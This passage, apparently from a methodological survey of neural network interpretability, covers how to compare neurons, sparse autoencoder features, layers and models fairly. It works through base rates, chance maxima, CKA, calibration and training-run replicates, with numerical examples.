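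Splitting a neuron into positive and negative poles makes sense in models whose neurons can have large negative activations, such as Llama and Qwen. A positive activation adds the neuron's vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two push the output in opposite directions. The split makes no difference for neurons whose activations can't go below zero, or for standard autoencoder features.

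Comparing features with unsplit neurons can therefore understate how well the neurons match them. A feature active on exactly the French texts would have a correlation of 0.24 with this neuron, below the 0.3 threshold in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, even though one pole matches it perfectly. How much this affected the 82% depends on how often Sonnet's neurons have strong negative activations.

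Splitting also doubles the number of candidates. With 500 independent inputs, the highest correlation due to chance typically rises from 0.15 for 1,024 neurons to 0.16 for 2,048 poles. The increase is small, but the researcher should still count the poles as separate tests and split every neuron, not just those whose match improves.

### Do learned features recur?

A trained model's neurons are fixed, but its learned features depend on a second round of training, and another run may produce different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only about half of the features for GPT-2 reappeared in almost every run.

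The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on smaller samples of activations and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the features one to one by the similarity of their weights and counted the close matches. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

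Even with 5 million tokens, the autoencoders still rebuilt the activations nearly as accurately as the reference, and probes limited to one feature detected known concepts about as well. So a researcher could find a good feature for a hypothesis in each autoencoder, but it might not be the same feature.

More data alone may not solve this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge under several conditions, including that the training objective has a single best set of features, apart from their order. If two different sets reconstruct the activations equally well, the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Ghosh and colleagues also note that the unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' work lie in small groups of directions that recur as groups. In that case, a claim about the group is safer than a claim about any one feature.

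Recurring features are not necessarily the units that the model computes with. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on a sparse model, where they knew which neurons the model used. They trained an autoencoder on the output of one MLP, with the correct number of units and the correct number active at a time. The learned vector closest to each true one had an average cosine of 0.465 with it. Random vectors would reach about 0.24, so the autoencoder did better than chance but did not recover the true units. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, did better, at 0.709.

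### A fair comparison

Templeton and colleagues measured how well descriptions fit randomly chosen units, Arora and colleagues measured how few units a behaviour needs, and Shone and Dunlap measured what a neuron contributes to the output. Features could do better on the first measure and neurons on the other two, and the results would still be consistent. None of these studies settles which kind of unit best matches a hypothesis written in advance.

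An experiment that could settle this for a given layer would go as follows:

1. Write the hypotheses and label the probing dataset before looking at any units. Hypotheses inspired by an autoencoder's features would favour features, and those inspired by neurons would favour neurons.
2. Take equal numbers of candidates from the same place. An MLP with 4,000 neurons gives 8,000 poles, to compare with an autoencoder of 8,000 features trained on the activations of those neurons, and with the 8,000 poles of a randomly rotated copy.
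3. For each hypothesis, choose the best unit of each kind on half of the documents. Score it on the other half with the same measure, such as correlation, and report precision and recall too.
4. Repeat this with autoencoders from several training runs and with several rotations.

A direction fitted on the first half and scored on the second would give a reference point for how much a single weighted sum can recover. If neurons did no better than the rotated units, they would not be special for these hypotheses. If features beat an equal number of neurons, their advantage could not come from having more candidates. A larger autoencoder might still be more useful in practice, which the researcher could measure separately by increasing the number of features.

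The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for French text and for "social security" suggest that the best type of unit may well differ between hypotheses. An average over all hypotheses would hide such differences, so the results should include the scores for each one.

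## Comparing layers and models

After finding a unit that matches a hypothesis, researchers often want to know whether another layer or a larger model has a better match. DeepBase, by Sellam and colleagues, makes part of this comparison easy because it stores the hypothesis values after the first analysis, so every later model is tested against the same labels. But two scores can still differ for reasons unrelated to what the layers compute.

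### What has to stay the same

| Held fixed | What can happen if it varies |
|---|---|
| Probing dataset | Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to respond to questions about songs on one dataset and to historical dates on another. |
| Base rate | A unit is active on 80% of the hypothesis's cases and 2% of other inputs. Its correlation is 0.47 at a base rate of 1% and 0.82 at 20%. |
| Granularity | A unit that is active on a random 5% of tokens is active somewhere in 64% of 20-token sentences. |
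| Measure | The same unit and hypothesis had an IoU of 0.43 and an AUC of 0.79 in an earlier example. |
| Threshold rule | A unit is above zero on 30% of inputs, and its top 0.5% are exactly the hypothesis's cases. Its IoU is 1 with a threshold at the top 0.5% and 0.017 with a threshold at zero. |
| Number of candidates | The best of many units scores higher by chance than the best of a few. |
| Probe capacity | On the same layer of ELMo, a linear probe learned random tags with 71% accuracy and a large MLP with 93%. |

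The base rate can differ between language models even on the same text, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose a query contains SELECT and ten other tokens, and one model treats SELECT as a single token while another splits it into three. The hypothesis is then true on 9% of tokens for the first model and 23% for the second. Keeping only the activation on each word's last token fixes this. Keeping the highest activation in each word would be worse, since a three-token word has three chances to produce a high one.

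A layer with more units tends to have a higher best score, even when everything else matches. Suppose two layers have 512 and 4,096 independent units, none related to the hypothesis, and both are tested on the same 500 independent inputs. The best absolute correlation is typically about 0.14 in the first layer and 0.17 in the second, by the same calculation that gave 0.15 for 1,024 units. All 4,608 units are equally likely to have the highest score, so the wider layer has the higher best correlation in eight of nine such comparisons on average.

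A layer with 4,096 units is more likely than one with 512 to have a high best score by luck. Choosing the best unit on half of the data and scoring it on the other half removes this advantage. Another option is to draw 512 of the 4,096 units at random, many times, and average the best score from each draw. This compares the layers at equal size, but it can understate how good the wide layer's best unit is. If the layer has one excellent unit, each draw has a one in eight chance of including it.

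A linear probe on 4,096 units has eight times as many weights as one on 512, so using the same type of probe on both layers doesn't equalise capacity. It is fairer to limit both probes to the same number of units and plot the held-out score as that number grows.

### Resolution and receptive fields

Network Dissection compares activation maps of different sizes with the same full-size annotations. For a 224 × 224 image, an early convolutional layer might have 56 × 56 positions, one for every 4 × 4 block of pixels, while a late layer might have 7 × 7, one for every 32 × 32 block.

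Suppose both layers have a unit that responds perfectly to a square object 16 pixels wide. The early unit has activation 1 at the 16 positions on the object, the late unit has activation 1 at the one position centred on it, and both have activation 0 elsewhere. After bilinear interpolation, with a threshold of 0.5, the early unit's active region misses only the corners of the object, so its IoU is 0.98. The late unit's active region covers about 630 pixels, compared with 256 for the object, so its IoU is 0.41. The late unit would also reach 0.98 for an object 128 pixels wide and aligned with the grid. The late layer therefore looks worse at small objects only because its grid is coarser.

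Scores also depend on the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect the activation at one position. A position that depends on only 11 × 11 pixels can't distinguish a patch of a bus from a patch of wall in the same colour, so early layers are unlikely to match large objects. In a late layer, one position can depend on most of the image, but a unit may detect dogs by their faces and be active only there. If the face covers 15% of the dog, the IoU for "dog" can't exceed 0.15, even if the unit detects every dog. Scores of this size are common among units that Network Dissection counts as detectors. The conference slides by Bau and colleagues show AlexNet units for cars at 0.13 and roads at 0.15.

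A researcher can measure the effect of a layer's grid resolution by shrinking the annotation to that resolution, enlarging it again and scoring the result as though it were a unit. The score is a ceiling for that layer and concept. Because the ceiling doesn't account for receptive fields, it also helps to repeat the comparison with one label per image, so that a unit active only on dogs' faces can still get full credit for detecting dogs.

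### Summarising a layer in one number

In an invented example, layers P and Q have 100 units each, scored by IoU. In layer P, one unit scores 0.30, 59 units score 0.05 and 40 score 0.01. In layer Q, 30 units score 0.15 and 70 score 0.02. The units that score above 0.04 match 25 different concepts in P and 10 in Q.

| Summary | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Best unit | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Units above 0.04 | 60 | 30 |
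| Units above 0.10 | 1 | 30 |
| Distinct concepts above 0.04 | 25 | 10 |
| Distinct concepts above 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.037 | 0.059 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.04 to 0.10 reverses the ranking. Bau and colleagues report that this did not happen with their networks, but other studies that use a cut-off need to check for it. The easiest way is to plot the number of units above each cut-off for each layer. If the curves for two layers cross, their ranking depends on the cut-off.

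Each summary suits a different claim. The best unit is the natural choice for a single hypothesis. The mean describes a randomly chosen unit, and adding 100 units that never activate to a 100-unit layer would halve it without removing anything useful. Counting the units above a cut-off includes duplicates that detect the same concept. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, 81 of the 256 units counted as object detectors but covered only 40 different objects. Counting distinct concepts avoids this, though the count still tends to grow with the number of units and can't exceed the number of labelled concepts.

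A probe score differs from these measures because it can stay high when no single unit matches a concept. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of AlexNet and retrained the layers above it. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. Yet the earlier rotation experiment showed that single units match far fewer concepts after such a rotation.

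Which layer looks best can depend on whether you compare the number of interpretable units or their share of the layer. The next table shows how many units people could interpret in each convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places.

| Layer | Units | Interpretable units | Share | Object units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 59% | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 49% | 22 | 9% |
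| 3 | 384 | 247 | 64% | 109 | 28% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 67% | 127 | 33% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 76% | 114 | 45% |

Layer 4 has the most interpretable units and the most object units, but layer 5 has the highest share of both.

The ranking of architectures also depends on the measure. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by the number of distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG comes first when that number is divided by the number of units. They prefer the count because it reflects how varied the concepts are, and they suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. But the last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 512 in VGG-16, which gives ResNet an advantage on the count. The larger layer is also a disadvantage on the per-unit measure, because Broden has only 1,197 concepts, so a layer of 2,048 units can't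 have more than about 0.58 distinct concepts per unit.

When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, they found many more distinct concepts, while the network's accuracy stayed nearly the same. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. The number of units therefore explains part of the difference between architectures, but probably not all of it. The wide version also lacked the original's fully connected layers, so width wasn't the only change.

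### Are larger vision models easier to interpret?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks without a fixed list of concepts. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates the unit more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

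All the networks scored around 0.8, and most of the differences were not significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. These scores also overstate how interpretable the networks are. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two test images came from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead of the very top and bottom. People could often tell what activated a unit most, but they understood much less about the rest of its behaviour.

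The comparison could have favoured GoogLeNet. The researchers took its units only from the last layers of its blocks, while for other convolutional networks they also included normalisation layers, which rescale activations. A follow-up found normalisation layers slightly harder to interpret than convolutional ones.

The follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaces the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people. For individual units, the automatic scores correlate at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human scores would allow. Automating the scores made it possible to test more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet again scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5). Network averages ranged only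 from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the variation came from how many uninterpretable units each network had.

Scores also varied within networks, starting high, falling over the first fifth of the layers, rising steadily, and falling again in the last tenth. Wider layers scored higher. The reported correlations are strong (0.85 for depth and 0.94 for width in convolutional and linear layers), but they were calculated from group averages, with 30 groups of layers for depth and only five for width. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so depth and width would predict the score of a single layer much less well. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the correlation with width may be due to something else, such as depth.

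Network Dissection ranked ResNet well above GoogLeNet, whereas these two studies rank GoogLeNet at least as high as ResNet. These results don't really conflict, because Network Dissection counts the different labelled concepts in one late layer, while the later studies average over units from many layers and accept any pattern that helps predict activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clear and distinct a unit's example images look, and finds that vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower. This fits the poor results for transformers but not the general finding that more accurate models are less interpretable. Scale alone doesn't seem to make individual vision units easier to interpret, but whether it makes them harder to interpret depends on the measure.

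### Subtracting each layer's own null

If chance or architecture raises scores more in some layers than in others, one remedy is to compare how far each layer exceeds its own null. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives a good reason to do this. It compares two ways of translating a language model's internal weights into lists of words and scores how coherent the lists are. The newer method scored higher, but it also scored higher on random matrices, so the raw scores greatly exaggerated its advantage. Similarly, a ResNet-50 in the 2024 study scored above chance before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

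Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a version that keeps perfect scores at 1. They shuffle the correspondence between inputs many times, take the score $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and calculate

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau}\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. They developed it for comparing whole networks, but it works for units too. For the best unit in the layers of 512 and 4,096 unrelated units, $\tau$ is about 0.17 and 0.20. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.15 in the narrow layer and 0.13 in the wide one.

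Subtracting the typical chance maximum from each layer's best score corrects well for weak matches but too much for strong ones. Suppose a narrow layer and a wide layer each have one unit with a true correlation of 0.5 and no other related units. The best score will be about 0.5 in both layers, because no unrelated unit comes close. The subtraction leaves 0.36 in the narrow layer and 0.33 in the wide one, although the two units are equally good. Scoring the chosen unit on new data avoids this problem.

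Increments are also hard to compare when the nulls are far apart. For example, if a random network scores 0.90 and the trained one 0.95 for one hypothesis, and they score 0.50 and 0.60 for another, the second increment is twice as large. But the first covers half of the remaining distance to a perfect score, and the second only a fifth. Neither scale is the correct one, so it is best to report the raw score and the null with any increment.

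### Unit 17 has no counterpart by index

Two training runs of the same architecture can learn the same things in a different order. In a simple layer, the output is

$$y=\sum_i v_i\,g(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights into unit $i$, $v_i$ the weights out of it, and $g$ is the non-linear function. Swapping units 17 and 58 along with their weights only changes the order of the sum. A layer of 512 units has about $10^{1166}$ equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights influence which one training arrives at. If unit 17 detects SELECT in one run, there is no reason to expect unit 17 to do so in another.

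A unit's index is more informative when one network is trained further from another's weights, but even then it isn't reliable. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on places. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units (54%) kept their concept. Unit 15 changed from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. When training went from places to ImageNet, 53% of units kept their concept.

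To match units between separate runs, a researcher records both networks on the same inputs and correlates every unit in one with every unit in the other. In this small example, the rows are units of the first network and the columns units of the second:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If each unit gets its closest match, A1 and A2 both get B1. If each unit can be used only once and the researcher starts with the strongest pair, A1 gets B1 and A2 is left with B2, at 0.10. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which raises the total from 1.00 to 1.65. Standard assignment algorithms find this matching without trying every possible one.

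When Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on their sparse language model, they matched each true unit to its closest learned feature, so one feature could match several units. They compared weight vectors, which made sense because both sets described the output of the same layer. Two separately trained networks don't share an output space, so comparing activations is safer. Matching is another search through many candidates, so the correlation of a matched pair needs checking on new inputs.

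Some units have no counterpart in another network. One network may have a single unit for SELECT where another combines two units. A researcher can still compare how well the two networks match a hypothesis, without matching their units, by finding the best SELECT unit in each network separately and comparing the held-out scores.

### Similarity without a hypothesis

Other measures compare two networks directly, without any labels. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same $n$ inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. In its linear form,

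$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if inputs have the same pattern of similarities in both layers, up to a change of scale. The layers can have different widths, and no unit in one has to correspond to a unit in the other.

CKA can't replace a hypothesis test. Rotating a layer doesn't change its CKA with any other layer, so AlexNet's last convolutional layer and its rotated copy have a CKA of 1, even though units in the copy detect far fewer concepts. CKA can also be low when both layers contain a perfect detector. Suppose two layers each have 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance. If one unit in each layer matches the hypothesis perfectly and the other 99 are uncorrelated with those in the other layer, the CKA is only 0.01.

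CKA also depends on layer width. For two unrelated layers, each with $d$ independent units of equal variance, CKA on $n$ inputs is about $d/(n+d)$. With 500 inputs, that gives 0.51 for layers of 512 units and 0.89 for layers of 4,096. Units in real layers are correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller.

Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating similarity scores matters for testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which vision and language models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, the CKA between each model pair's best-matching layers had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's performance. After calibration for width and for the search over layers, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with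 scale.

Another measure's correlation with performance stayed near 0.85 after calibration. This measure is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. By chance, it would be about $10/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, whatever the width. So as models get larger, they may become more similar in which inputs are close together, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* applies the same kind of calibration to all its measures, since comparing a calibrated measure with an uncalibrated one would reintroduce the original problem.

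### Training runs as replicates

With hundreds of units in each layer, it's tempting to treat every unit as an independent piece of evidence about the model. Suppose that models P and Q have 500 units each, with mean scores of 0.20 and 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.10 among the units. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{500}+\frac{0.10^2}{500}}\approx0.0063,$$

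which gives a p-value of about 0.002. But all 500 units come from one training run. If retraining the same model shifts its mean by a standard deviation of 0.02, two runs of one model will often differ by as much as P and Q do. This test would declare a significant difference between a model and a retrained copy of itself about 67% of the time. With 4,096 units per layer, it would do so 88% of the time, because more units make the estimate for each run more precise without adding any runs.

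Now suppose the researcher trains each model five times:

| Run | P | Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The average difference is still 0.02. If the runs of P and Q are unrelated, a standard t-test gives a 95% interval of −0.014 to 0.054, which includes zero. If each run of Q started from the matching run of P, the researcher can use the five differences instead, and the interval narrows to between 0.008 and 0.032. Pairing helps here because when a run of P scores high, the matching run of Q does too. Pairing runs of different architectures after seeing which scores match well isn't valid.

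In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a claim about one trained network from a claim about the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and published all 25 networks so that others need not repeat the training, which took 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips per run. The original BERT beat all 25 on one standard task and did worse on another, though small differences in training may have contributed. Their Multi-Bootstrap method calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of runs and, separately, of test examples, both with replacement, and recalculating the average each time.

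For hypothesis tests, the same idea leads to this design:

1. Train each model several times, and pair the runs if one model derives from the other.
2. Use the same hypotheses, probing dataset, granularity and measure for every run.
3. In each run, choose the best unit for each hypothesis on half of the documents and score it on the other half.
4. For each hypothesis, subtract P's score from Q's, within pairs of runs if there are any and between averages otherwise.
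5. Resample runs, hypotheses and documents to get an interval for the average difference.

With $R$ pairs of runs and $H$ hypotheses, and ignoring the error from a finite number of documents, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_H^2}{H}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{RH}.$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is how much the overall difference varies between pairs of runs, $\sigma_H$ is how much it varies between hypotheses, and $\sigma_E$ is the remaining variation. Testing more hypotheses doesn't reduce the first term. If $\sigma_R$ is 0.02 and there are five pairs, the standard error can't fall below about 0.009. The second term belongs in the interval only if the claim extends beyond the tested hypotheses to similar ones. Closely related hypotheses, such as those for a phrase and its two ends, should be resampled together.

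Resampling only five runs tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Five runs are also too few for a test that swaps the two models' labels within pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six pairs, it is 0.031.

Published comparisons rarely repeat training with different random seeds. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues used one trained network per condition, so its intervals describe only the variation among units. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over 100 neurons per model and used the same random seed for all 35 models. In their test of neuron descriptions, the sparse model scored 0.20 higher than a dense model of the same width, and retraining would probably not erase that gap. But that dense model scored only 0.06 higher than a narrower one, a difference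 that could easily come from variation between training runs.

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet three times from new starting weights, and the number of detectors hardly changed. They also trained one version with batch normalisation, a method that rescales activations during training, and it had clearly fewer detectors. This drop is more convincing because it was large compared with the differences between ordinary runs. Still, only one network used batch normalisation. Even if the method made no difference, that network would have had a one-in-five chance of having the fewest detectors of the five.
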